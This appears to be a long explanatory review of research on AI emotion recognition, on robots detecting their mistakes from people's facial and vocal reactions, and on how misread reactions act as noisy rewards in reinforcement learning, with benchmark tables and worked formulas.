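Averaging ratings on a scale can also hide disagreement. According to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), workers rate valence in MSP-Podcast from 1 to 7 and the dataset uses the average. If five workers rate a clip 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6, its official valence is 4, the middle of the scale, even though two of them heard something clearly unpleasant and two heard something clearly pleasant.

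### Recent scores

The scores below use several measures. *Accuracy* is the share of clips labelled correctly, and it flatters a system that always gives the most common answer. *Unweighted average recall* corrects for this by calculating the share correct for each emotion and then averaging those shares. The *F1 score* combines recall (how many of the angry clips the system found) with precision (how many of the clips it called angry were angry):

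F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zheng and colleagues score descriptions that name several emotions with a more lenient measure, the *HIT rate*. Scorers first group words with similar meanings, then count a description as correct if the true label appears anywhere in it.

| Test | Material | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | Scripted emotional sentences, six emotions | GPT-audio, voice and words | 91% accuracy |
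| MELD | Television dialogue, seven emotions | GPT-audio, words only | 61% accuracy |
| MELD | The same | Light-MER, all channels | 57% HIT |
| IEMOCAP | Actors in conversation | Light-MER, all channels | 61% HIT |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcast speech, five emotions | Qwen2.5-Omni, voice | 37% average recall |
| AffectNet | Photographs of faces, five emotions | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 64% average recall |
| MIME | Video clips, many with missing or damaged channels, seven emotions | Gemini 3.1 Flash | F1 of 47 out of 100 |

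A high score on eNTERFACE'05, such as the 91 per cent at the top, is mostly evidence that a model understands the words, because the test's sentences were written to express particular emotions. One of them is "Aaaaah a cockroach!!!" Jing and Laban found that GPT-audio, an OpenAI model that accepts sound, got more than 80 per cent right from the transcripts alone. A simple classifier given only the sentences got a perfect score, because the same few sentences recur throughout the test.

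The HIT scores should also be discounted, because a model that names more emotions is more likely to include the right one. When Zheng and colleagues trained Light-MER to write more briefly, its score on IEMOCAP fell from 65.6 to 61.5, which they attribute to shorter descriptions mentioning fewer of the benchmark's label words.

*Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the source of the MIME figures, tested seven models on 2,000 clips. None reached an F1 of 0.50. The seven did not include OpenAI's or Google's largest models, so the results show the kinds of error models make but are weak evidence of the best performance possible. No model identified more than 22 per cent of the clips showing disgust. Gemini 3.1 Flash recognised 68 per cent of the neutral clips, but its F1 for neutral was only 0.41, which implies that about 29 per cent of the clips it called neutral were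 neutral. It seems to have defaulted to "neutral" when it couldn't identify an emotion.

Jia and colleagues also had the models describe the cues in each clip before naming an emotion. All seven got better marks for the description than for the reasoning that followed. Qwen3.5-plus got 6.7 out of 10 for its descriptions and 5.3 for its reasoning. In the child's case, such a model might correctly report a small smile and a flat voice, then draw the wrong conclusion. Qwen3.5-plus gave all these marks, including its own, which were the highest for both description and reasoning. Three human experts checked 173 of the answers and agreed closely with its marks, so any bias in its own favour was probably small.

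### Models against people

Benchmarks like MELD have no separate human score because people's judgements are used as the correct answers. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared people and machines directly, using recordings of professional actors each trying to convey a particular emotion. The 36 silent videos showed the actors only from the neck down. In the 42 sound clips, they spoke nonsense sentences, so only their tone of voice could convey the emotion.

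Three of Google's Gemini models answered a multiple-choice question about each clip 20 times. Piterman and colleagues compared the models' answers with those from earlier research, in which 1,231 people had judged the videos and 427 had judged the voices.

| Correct answers (%) | Body, positive emotions | Body, negative emotions | Voice, positive emotions | Voice, negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
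| People | 76 | 77 | 45 | 46 |
| Gemini Pro 2 (experimental) | 85 | 59 | 53 | 44 |
| Gemini Flash 2 | 80 | 51 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 64 | 53 | 36 | 38 |

Overall, all three models were worse than people on gestures, but Pro 2 and Flash 2 matched people on voices. That is a modest achievement, because people were right less than half the time when judging tone without words.

People recognised pleasant and unpleasant emotions equally well, but the two newer models were markedly better at recognising pleasant ones. Piterman and colleagues call this a positivity bias and suspect that training on human preferences rewarded the models for being agreeable. This is plausible, but they tested no model from before that training, and they acknowledge that the initial training data may also have contained too many happy examples.

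A machine that overlooks displeasure would be a poor judge of its own performance. However, many of the mistakes in this experiment confused one negative emotion with another. The models often labelled angry or sad gestures as disgust, and frightened ones as shame. A system that only needed to know whether someone was pleased would still have been right in these cases. "Hurt" was more worrying, since no model ever recognised it in the videos, and Pro 1.5 sometimes labelled it "happy".

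The experiment was also smaller than its statistics suggest. The tests counted all 20 answers to a clip as separate observations, so one badly misread clip could account for 20 errors, and there were only 14 positive and 20 negative gesture clips. Piterman and colleagues collected the models' answers in February and March 2025, and Google has since released several newer generations of models.

Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. Piterman and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT-4o beat the human average on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people name a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes. However, *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) found that the pooled judgements of a crowd still beat AI at recognising emotions. In *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, from the University of Geneva, six language models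 averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 per cent for people. Those tests cover how to behave in an emotionally charged situation. A model that correctly answers that a disappointed child needs encouragement can still fail to recognise when a child is disappointed.

### When another channel helps

Adding a channel usually helps. For example, Zheng and colleagues ran Light-MER on the same nine datasets with different channels available, and its average score was 66.4 with voice and words, 65.7 with video and words, and 74.6 with all three. The average mixes different measures, so its exact size means little. On MER2023, a Chinese dataset, adding the third channel raised the score from 59 to 76.

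But on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of online videos of people giving their opinions, the score fell from 80 with voice and words to 77 when the face was added. The speakers often say outright that they loved or hated something, so a face or a voice can add little to the words except noise.

Jia and colleagues argue that sound is most useful when the picture is poor. When the face was slightly degraded, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored an F1 of 50 with sound and 37 without it. The claim is plausible, but the two scores come from different clips, which may not have been equally difficult. In the same benchmark, Gemini did better on clips with no sound at all (51) than on complete ones (45), probably because the silent clips were easier. A similar difference in difficulty could have exaggerated the benefit of sound.

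Results on MELD show more clearly that an extra channel can reduce accuracy. Jing and Laban gave GPT-audio the transcripts of the television dialogue, first alone and then with the sound. Adding the sound lowered its accuracy from 60 to 58 per cent with a brief instruction, and from 61 to 54 per cent with a longer one that included advice on resolving conflicts between words and voice. The same advice had produced the model's best score on the scripted sentences.

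Part of the trouble is that MELD's labellers knew what the characters had just said, while the model got each line by itself. When Jing and Laban supplied the preceding lines for 704 of the clips, accuracy with sound rose from 52 to 57 per cent, still no better than accuracy from words alone, which had risen to 58 per cent.

### Cheerful words in a flat voice

Earlier experiments had found that audio models tend to follow the words when the voice contradicts them. Jing and Laban cite one in which models did so even after being told to trust the voice. Those experiments mostly used conflicts that researchers had created. In October 2026, Jing and Laban measured how much words and voice disagree in existing recordings and tested whether models make more mistakes as the disagreement grows.

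They placed the words and the voice of each clip in the same three-dimensional space. Its axes are valence, arousal (how worked up someone is) and dominance (how much in control), and each runs from −1 to 1. A dictionary of rated words gave the position of the transcript, and a speech network gave the position of the voice. If the child's words were at (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) and her voice at (−0.2, −0.5, −0.1), the distance between them would be

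d = √(0.9² + 0.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.24

To turn distances into probabilities, Jing and Laban fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in each collection, one for clips whose channels roughly agree and one for clips whose channels conflict. A clip's *incongruence score* is the probability that it belongs to the second group:

p = π₂N₂(d) / (π₁N₁(d) + π₂N₂(d))

Here N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the two curves at distance d, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of clips in each group.

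To check the score, two people listened to 180 of the scripted sentences and judged whether the words and voice conflicted. They heard a conflict in about 16 per cent of the clips with low scores and in 85 to 92 per cent of the rest. They agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so whether a voice contradicts the words is partly a matter of opinion.

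Jing and Laban then estimated the factor by which GPT-audio's odds of making a mistake change when the incongruence score rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between clips. They allowed for the emotion, clip length and several other influences. A factor above 1 means mistakes become more likely as the score rises.

| Recordings | Words only | Words and voice |
|---|---|---|
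| eNTERFACE'05 (scripted sentences) | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD (television dialogue) | 1.11 (not significant) | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI (spontaneous opinions) | 1.22 | 1.20 |

With the voice included, conflict was associated with more mistakes in all three collections. The effect is small. On MELD, an odds ratio of 1.15 would raise the model's error rate from about 44 per cent to roughly 47 per cent.

Jing and Laban conclude that the model has trouble reconciling two channels that disagree. The first column fits this explanation only for the scripted sentences, where conflict led to extra mistakes only when the model had the voice. On CMU-MOSEI, the model made just as many extra mistakes with only the transcript, so trouble reconciling the channels can't explain those. The transcripts of those clips may themselves have been unusual or misleading, a possibility Jing and Laban discuss.

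To further support their explanation, they trained ordinary classifiers on the six numbers that describe each clip's words and voice. These did *better* when the channels conflicted, because the combination of, say, neutral words and a furious voice was a useful clue. So the signal can contain the information needed to resolve a conflict. But the classifiers, unlike the language models, had learned from labelled examples from this collection, which may be enough to explain the difference.

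The results also varied between models and methods. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni showed a similar tendency on MELD, too weak to be statistically reliable, and none on CMU-MOSEI. GLM-4-Voice, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was too inaccurate overall to show whether it had the same tendency. On MELD, GPT-audio's effect disappeared when Jing and Laban measured the voice with a different speech network.

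Angry and sad clips were often easier, not harder, to recognise when the words did not match, perhaps because those voices are so distinctive. On MELD, recognition fell most for neutral lines. The method had to leave out a fifth of the MELD clips because their words weren't in the dictionary. Most of these were very short, such as "Okay" or "What?", and a child's first response to an explanation may be no longer.

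The score itself may be the most useful part of this work for the tutoring robot. Jing and Laban suggest using a high score as a warning that the system's reading is unreliable. If the child's voice and words are far apart, the robot could avoid drawing any conclusion from "Great, another one".

### Conflict and concealment

A child who says cheerful words in a flat voice might be hiding disappointment. She might also be tired, have mixed feelings, or always speak that way. Wang and Zhou argue in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (November 2026) that researchers have failed to distinguish these cases. Their paper proposes research and has no results yet.

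Wang and Zhou discuss two benchmarks that test models on conflicting channels. CA-MER contains clips in which the picture and the sound point to different emotions. EmoMM also includes clips with missing channels, and models tested on it tended to make too little use of the video. Both benchmarks test which emotion a model reports when the channels disagree, but not whether it can tell if the person was trying to hide something.

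People can also hide an emotion without creating a conflict between face, voice and words that a recogniser could detect. Wang and Zhou give the example of someone who watches a horror film with a neutral face while feeling afraid. If that person says nothing, the recogniser has only the neutral face to work from, and no other signal contradicts it. An earlier system for detecting hidden emotion used recordings of brain activity as well as video, but recording brain activity is impractical for an ordinary product.

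Wang and Zhou propose a dataset that labels each clip with the emotion the person showed, the emotion they felt, and whether they were concealing it. Observers can supply the first label, but the other two have to come from the participants or from the design of the experiment. For instance, researchers could ask people to keep a straight face during a frightening film. Editing a sad face to look neutral would create a conflict between channels, but it would not show that anyone had hidden a feeling, so Wang and Zhou would use edited clips only for side experiments.

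Their planned recogniser would track action units and changes over time. It would list every emotion it found in a clip, estimate the strength of each, and use the overall balance to work out which one was hidden. They object to treating a conflicting channel as noise, yet they describe that channel as "noisy" in their network design and aim to make the network robust to it. If the child's voice is the only sign of her disappointment, a system that learns to discount the conflicting channel would discard that evidence.

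The proposal also repeats a popular claim that faces convey 55 per cent of emotion in daily interaction, voices 38 per cent and words 7 per cent. That claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-audio's score of 61 per cent on MELD from transcripts alone.

Even the proposed dataset would depend on participants reporting their feelings honestly, and a child who hides her disappointment from a robot may well hide it from the researcher who asks about it afterwards.

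## Why are reactions harder to read in a live interaction?

The standard emotion datasets don't record what people thought of a machine's last action. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) collected these judgements from people while they talked to a robot. They found that software analysing those people's faces could not detect when they had noticed a mistake.

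### A robot that made mistakes on purpose

Forty people each had six conversations with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, which explained recipes and asked questions. The scripted conversations contained four kinds of mistake: the robot interrupted, gave too much information, gave too little, or made an irrelevant comment. After each reply, participants pressed a button to record whether the robot's last remark had seemed like a mistake. They marked 27 per cent of the 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

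Earlier researchers had usually asked outsiders to judge the user's reaction, or had assumed that users noticed every mistake in the script. The button made both unnecessary.

The detector had to find the right moment in each exchange before it could judge it:

1. It tracked 468 points on the face and picked the three moments with the most movement, at least a second apart.
2. It cut out about a second of video around each moment.
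3. One neural network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and a second network read the sequence and gave a score for "mistake".

Janssens and colleagues measured the results by *AUC*, the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. The best of the many versions they tried scored 0.48, no better than guessing, though the exact figure means little because the test exchanges came from only about four people.

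To check whether the detector's design was at fault, the researchers retrained it on 139 short clips from Tenor, an online library, in which people looked either plainly confused or neutral. This time the AUC was 0.78, so the design can recognise an obvious expression. But the test used only about 28 clips, and the detector would have matched its 70 per cent accuracy by always answering "confused".

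The clips were also easier because none lasted more than four seconds, so the software did not have to search for the right moment. In a sample of the conversations, it had found only 30 of the 49 moments that the researchers had marked by hand. Some of the gap between 0.48 and 0.78 may come from the software analyzing the wrong part of the video.

### People could not tell either

Janssens and colleagues then gave the task to 17 people, who watched 20 whole exchanges without sound and labelled each one "mistake" or "no mistake". On average they were right 56 per cent of the time. Users had reported a mistake in only six of the 20 exchanges, so answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 per cent. The best rater matched that score, and the worst scored 35 per cent.

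The comparison is a little unfair, since a rater who always answers "no mistake" never finds one. But the raters' answers contained very little information by any measure. They answered "mistake" for 50 per cent of the exchanges that contained one and for 41 per cent of those that did not. When a rater answered "mistake", the chance that the user had noticed one rose from 30 per cent to

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.41) = 0.34

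The raters agreed with one another no more than expected by chance (kappa = −0.01), which suggests that most of the clips contained no clear sign, accurate or misleading. A misleading sign, such as a smile that looked like approval, would have made many raters wrong about the same clips. The main exceptions were some exchanges without a mistake, in which the user's face was neutral and most raters answered correctly.

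### Noticed but not shown

Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. If so, a better recogniser would not help, because the child shows no reaction for the camera to record.

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) interviewed people who had built and packed things with a robot arm. One had not planned to report a mistake because they doubted the robot could fix it. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. People may hold back a frown for the same reasons.

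Several features of the recipe experiment could have made people less expressive than usual. It took place in a laboratory, where participants probably expected mistakes and had nothing to lose from them. The button gave them another way to object. The robot also never responded to their expressions, so they may have stopped bothering. Janssens and colleagues raise all these possibilities, but their experiment cannot separate the effects. A child with a fractions test the next day would have more to lose from a mistake and might show more.

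Neither the detector nor the raters had audio, so cues such as a sigh or a puzzled "what?" were missing. The result therefore applies only to what people express with their faces and bodies.

Adding sound does not solve the problem by itself, however. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect errors in nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both built on large language models. Entrants could use the voice and the words as well as the face. The organisers' own detector caught 40 per cent of the errors and raised 163 false alarms, and its overall score implies that about five in six of its alarms were false. It was a fairly simple model and two teams beat it, so better detection is possible. But part of the difficulty was again that users did not react to every error.

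### Early and late reactions

When a person does react, the reaction may come long after its cause. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks to serve anyone who came by. It made 43 errors in front of customers, some of them planned, and customers visibly reacted to 42.

On average, the first visible sign came 18.8 seconds after the customer could have noticed the error. The delays varied so much that a few very late reactions probably pulled the average up. Even so, a fixed timing rule, such as the one TAMER used for key presses, would fail badly here. The Mountain Car agent would take about 125 actions in 18.8 seconds.

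One mistake can also produce several reactions. In one order, the robot dropped a coffee capsule, mimed putting it in the machine, closed the lid and brewed a cup of hot water. Closing the lid was the correct next step, but a customer who had seen the capsule fall might well groan when the robot did it. A system that attributed each groan to its latest action would learn not to close the lid. Customers reacted again to the consequences of 14 of the 22 errors that the robot did not correct immediately.

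Other reactions come early. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), people reacted on average half a second after a robot arm dropped a box of pasta while unpacking a crate. In a follow-up, five people watched the arm sort pipes and joints into bins. They reacted on average 0.02 seconds before observers could be certain that an error was happening, because many of the errors began with a visible change in the arm's path.

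Early reactions would be especially useful if a robot could recognise them and stop in time. Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could recognise them in *Bad Idea, Right?*. They showed 29 people short videos, such as one of someone swinging on a rope towards a branch, and stopped each video just before the outcome. The viewers said whether they expected things to end well or badly. Software that analysed their faces in the last three seconds predicted their answers with 51 to 55 per cent accuracy, compared with about 53 per cent for always predicting "well".

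*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round of the contest that included the recordings. The organisers' detector reached an AUC of 0.56 on them. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat that detector on at least one of the contest's tasks.

### Reactions to something else

Customers of the coffee robot reacted to their friends, their phones and people walking past, as well as to the robot. They smiled after 60 per cent of its errors, but in 62 per cent of visits they also smiled at other times. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a share of errors and the second a share of visits, but they give no reason to treat a smile as a sign of success.

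Some other signs were more informative. Customers grimaced after 21 per cent of errors and never at other times. They looked shocked after 23 per cent of errors, and at other times in only 3 per cent of visits. In the terms used earlier for scowls and anger, a grimace was highly specific to errors but not reliable. A robot that relied on grimaces to detect errors would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss about four errors in five.

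Being in a group made people more expressive but not easier to read. Customers in groups said something informative about 96 per cent of the errors, compared with 15 per cent for customers on their own. They also produced about four sentences a minute that had nothing to do with the robot or the task, while customers on their own produced almost none. In a classroom, the robot would pick up more comments on its explanation, but also far more conversation about other things.

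Even a reaction to the robot may not be a complaint. The detector in the pasta experiment raised about one false alarm every two trials, all from reactions to other things the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. People also looked relieved when the arm worked properly after an error. The software responded to large changes in a person's face and could not distinguish pleasant surprises from unpleasant ones. Customers of the coffee robot reacted similarly when it succeeded at a step it had failed before, and one said, "oh it worked this time".

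Faces also move for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as bright light or a yawn. The survey *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises researchers to look for correlations between cues and failures, without assuming that a cue has a meaning of its own. But a correlation found in one setting may not hold in another. In the pasta experiment, 16 of the 17 facial movements the software measured differed in strength between moments with and without an error. The exception was lowering the brow, the central movement in a frown. Yet brow-lowering did differ between viewers who expected a video to end badly and those who expected it to end well.

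### Slight movements, talking and covered faces

Some viewers in the experiment with unfinished videos showed only subtle surprise or no reaction. Reactions also faded as the session went on, and the recordings contained many yawns, sneezes and hands on faces. A detector sensitive enough to pick up slightly raised eyebrows will also pick up many of these movements.

In a live conversation, people's faces also move because they are talking. The detector used by Janssens and colleagues selected the moments when the face moved most, and each exchange included the user's spoken reply, so it may have picked up people forming words more often than people looking puzzled. Its best version also kept only one frame in five, which would leave about two frames of an expression lasting a fifth of a second.

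A covered face can cause an error even after it is uncovered. When the software in the pasta experiment could not see a face clearly, it recorded every facial movement as zero, as if the person had gone still. When someone lowered a hand from their mouth, the measurements jumped and could set off a false alarm. In the hallway, people used their phones in 38 per cent of visits and recorded the robot in 44 per cent, and the phones often blocked their faces.

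### What is normal for each person

No two participants in the pasta experiment reacted the same way to the falling box. Two of the 23 reacted every time the arm picked something up, despite a practice session meant to get them used to it, and the detector raised two false alarms per trial for these people. Two others reported seeing the box fall but showed no visible reaction, and the detector missed the error both times.

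Stiber and colleagues left all four out of their training data. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn what a reaction looks like, but it means the main results describe people who react clearly and only to errors, and a tutoring robot cannot select its pupils that way. Parreira and colleagues made a similar selection with the unfinished videos. Only 14 of their 29 viewers were visibly reactive, and for those 14, accuracy rose to between 58 and 60 per cent.

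Learning an individual's habits helps somewhat. When Stiber and colleagues adjusted the detector to each person in the sorting task, using one trial for training and the rest for testing, it identified errors 0.74 seconds sooner. Only five people took part, and the detector still took several seconds to identify them.

### People who know that the robot is watching

A person may behave differently after learning a robot is reading her face. If she knows it counts a smile as praise, she can smile on purpose, which turns the smile into explicit feedback. She may also keep her face blank because she dislikes being monitored.

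An audience affects reactions even when no machine is involved. Earlier research had found that people react more visibly when an experimenter is present, so Stiber and colleagues kept the experimenter out of the room when the pasta fell. Bremers and colleagues also cite evidence that people's brains respond differently during a task when they feel watched.

The closest evidence about robots comes from the experiment with building and packing. Half of the 28 participants worked with a robot arm that monitored their faces and speech and asked how things were going when it detected signs of trouble. The other half had to report errors themselves. Among people who reported an error, those in the first group did so sooner, after 9.8 seconds versus 11.2 seconds in the building task and 4.0 seconds versus 6.7 seconds in the packing task. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions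 encouraged people to speak up faster.

Another possible explanation is that the robot would often have asked its questions before the slowest people said anything, so their late reports never entered the average. The remaining reports would be faster even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The experiment also lasted only one session, which is too short to show whether people learn to perform for such a robot.

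### Where detection has worked

The robot that asked questions is the best example here of a system that used reactions successfully in real time. It caught every error its users noticed in both tasks. But it detected only 39 per cent of those errors from reactions in the building task and 54 per cent in the packing task, and users reported the rest aloud. The robot also ignored any reaction that came more than three seconds after its arm had stopped moving, and it asked the user about each suspected error before acting on it.

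In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) reported results from a neck-worn device with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks. They recorded people watching videos in a laboratory. Some videos showed a person or a robot failing, such as a robot falling over during a football match, and others showed nothing going wrong. They excluded five people whose recordings were poor, which left data from 25.

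The best detector, which used the neck cameras, was right 66 per cent of the time on people it had not seen before. Always answering "neutral" would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. With the two kinds of video weighted equally, the detector was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A detector that used an ordinary camera and standard face-reading software was right 61 per cent of the time. So the faces contained some information about the failures, and the neck cameras captured more of it.

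Accuracy rose to 85 per cent when the detector was trained on 5 per cent of one person's data and tested on the rest. This suggests that a short period of calibration could be very valuable, but the test was fairly easy because Parreira and colleagues picked the training data at random from the whole recording. At 12 frames a second, that is about one training frame every 1.7 seconds, so most test frames would have had a close neighbour in the training data. The detector could score well by recognising how the person was sitting during a particular video. A robot calibrated in one lesson would have to read reactions in later lessons without any training frames from them.

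A system that detects a robot's errors from people's reactions may score well partly because other changes during the session help it. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) recorded 26 people talking to a robot that failed three times in a row. Their best detector was 94 per cent accurate when they trained and tested it on the same person. But all the "no error" frames came from before the first failure and all the "error" frames from after it, and they shuffled the frames before dividing them into training and test sets. Anything that changed during the session, such as a person's posture, would have helped the detector. When they trained it on reactions to the first failure and tested it on reactions to the later ones, accuracy fell to 74 per cent. They did not test it on new people.

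| Study | What went wrong | How the researchers decided the right answer | Result on new people | Result on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janssens and colleagues | Scripted mistakes in conversation | The user's button press | AUC 0.48 | Not tested |
| Cao and colleagues | Errors in conversation | Observers' view of the robot's behaviour | 40% of errors caught, 163 false alarms | Not tested |
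| Liu and colleagues | Three failures in a row in conversation | Whether the robot had failed yet | Not tested | 94% accuracy, or 74% for later failures |
| Parreira and colleagues, neck cameras | Failures in videos | Which video was playing | 66% accuracy | 85% accuracy |
| Stiber and colleagues, sorting task | Visible errors by a robot arm | Observers' marking of the error and the reaction | About three-quarters of errors caught | Faster by 0.74 seconds |

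These results differ partly because the failures differ. A falling box is easy to see and happens at a definite moment. A robot that gives too much detail about a recipe makes a milder mistake, and there is no clear moment to react to it. Janssens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a robot gave instructions for building a Lego model. The study's detector could identify technical failures from users' head and shoulder movements, but it was less effective when the robot broke a social rule, which some users had not seen as a mistake.

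People also have more reason to respond when they need the robot to succeed. The coffee robot's customers were waiting for a drink, and they physically stepped in to help after 44 per cent of its errors. Someone listening to a scripted recipe in a laboratory has less reason to respond because they don't need the recipe.

Viewers may not react clearly to a failure they have little reason to care about. The 2026 contest included webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos of failures at home. The organisers' detector correctly identified an average of 50 per cent of each kind of video, the same as guessing. In their study with the neck cameras, Parreira and colleagues suggest that people watching at home may be more distracted than people in a laboratory.

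The remaining difference comes from how researchers built the tests. In the pasta experiment, the detector learned from reactions that observers had seen and marked, and its training excluded people who showed nothing. Janssens and colleagues counted every mistake that a user reported, whether or not it showed on the user's face. This made their test much harder and closer to what a tutoring robot faces. A child will probably look up if the robot knocks a pile of counters off the table, but if it explains common denominators badly, she may nod politely or not realise that the explanation was at fault.

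## How does a misread reaction act as an error in the reward?

When a child nods politely through a bad explanation, the tutoring robot may receive a reward of +1 instead of −1. One mistake like this matters little among hundreds of rewards. The effect of many such mistakes depends on how often they happen and whether they are equally common for every action.

Let r be what the child really thinks of an explanation, with +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The system reads approval as disapproval with probability e+, and disapproval as approval with probability e−. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) uses the same two probabilities for any two-valued reward that an agent observes imperfectly. These errors can occur even when the recognition software works correctly. If a child who disapproves smiles politely, the software may correctly label the expression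 as a smile, but if the system then turns the smile into +1, the mistake counts towards e−.

### The average reward

When the child approves, the system receives +1 with probability 1 − e+ and −1 with probability e+. On average it receives

(1 − e+)(+1) + e+(−1) = 1 − 2e+

When she disapproves, it receives on average

(1 − e−)(−1) + e−(+1) = −1 + 2e−

One formula covers both cases, as substituting +1 or −1 for r confirms:

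average reward received = (1 − e+ − e−)r + (e− − e+)

It also works for averages. If children's true reactions to an explanation average 0.2, putting 0.2 in place of r gives the average reward the system receives for that explanation.

The first term shrinks the difference between good and bad explanations. If e+ is 0.1 and e− is 0.4, the multiplier is 0.5, so two explanations whose true averages differ by 0.4 appear to differ by only 0.2. The second term adds the same amount to every reward, whatever the child thinks. Here it is +0.3, which is positive because the system mistakes disapproval for approval more often than the reverse.

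Accuracy can be a poor guide to the multiplier, which statisticians call Youden's index. Suppose children approve of 90 per cent of explanations and a recogniser reports approval every time. The recogniser is 90 per cent accurate, but e+ is 0 and e− is 1, so the multiplier is 0 and the robot learns nothing. The people who watched silent clips of the recipe robot's users had a multiplier of only 0.09.

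### The cost of random errors

If both error rates equal e, the constant disappears and the average reward is (1 − 2e)r. An error rate of 15 per cent leaves 70 per cent of the signal.

The amount of data needed grows faster than the signal shrinks. The random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of reactions, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many reactions. When approval and disapproval are nearly balanced, errors barely change how much individual rewards vary, so an error rate of e multiplies the data needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)².

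The table applies this to two explanations, one that children like 60 per cent of the time and one that they like 50 per cent of the time. The last column gives the number of reactions needed for the expected gap between the two averages to be twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance.

| Error rate | Signal left | Data needed, compared with perfect reading | Reactions needed to each explanation |
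|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 times | 200 |
| 15% | 70% | 2 times | 400 |
| 22% | 56% | 3 times | 630 |
| 34% | 32% | 10 times | 1,950 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times | 20,000 |
| 50% | 0% | No amount is enough | – |

The 22 and 34 per cent rows match the best and worst conditions in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. If a class gives the robot ten reactions a day to each explanation, the robot needs 20 days if it reads every reaction correctly and 195 days, about a school year, if it misreads 34 per cent of them.

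Misreadings increase the amount of data a robot needs even more when nearly everyone reacts the same way. To tell an explanation that 95 per cent of children like from one that 90 per cent like, a robot that misreads 15 per cent of reactions needs almost five times as much data as one that makes no errors, rather than twice as much. This is because such reactions vary little to begin with, so the errors add most of the variation.

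Wang and colleagues proved a related result for agents that plan ahead. If the agent knows its error rates, e+ and e−, and corrects for them, the amount of data it needs grows by at most a factor on the order of 1/(1 − e+ − e−)². This is an upper limit for one learning method, so an agent may need less data.

### At and beyond 50 per cent

At 50 per cent error, the reward carries no information about how the person reacted. Above that, the multiplier is negative, and the system learns to prefer whatever people dislike. When the two error rates differ, the multiplier changes sign where e+ and e− add up to 1.

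In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) simulated a teacher who judged every action of a robot. In one task the robot sorted plain objects from patterned ones, and in the other it found its way through a maze. The teacher had one preferred action for each situation and gave +1 if the robot took it and −1 if not. The researchers then reversed a set share of these judgements at random and ran 1,000 training sessions at each error rate.

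| Wrong judgements | Steps to learn sorting | Steps to learn the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | Never learned | Never learned |

The figures are the number of steps within which 99 per cent of sessions succeeded. Learning failed at 50 per cent error, as the formula predicts, but at lower error rates it slowed more than predicted. At 30 per cent error, the formula predicts a need for about six times as much data, but the robot took eight times as many steps for sorting and 14 times as many for the maze. One likely reason is that the table describes the slowest sessions. The robot also had to learn the right action in many situations, so a run of errors in one of them could delay the whole session.

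Najar and colleagues also gave the robot a correct reward for reaching the end of the maze. With that reward and no teacher, it learned the maze in every session, though slowly. When they added a teacher who was wrong half the time, it never learned the maze, because the teacher's random feedback came at every step and outweighed the correct reward.

They did not test error rates above 50 per cent. Evidence of a reversal comes from language models, which companies often train by having a program check their answers. A checker that passes a wrong answer makes the same kind of error as a robot that mistakes disapproval for approval. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model to write Python programs and randomly changed some of the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 13 per cent of a separate set of problems.

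| Right programs rejected (e+) | Wrong programs accepted (e−) | Multiplier | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A slightly negative multiplier wiped out almost all of the model's ability. Programs that ran past the length limit also received no reward, and Rad and colleagues suspect this may have made the collapse worse. The two rows with a multiplier of 0.3 suggest that accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, which is a concern for systems that overlook displeasure.

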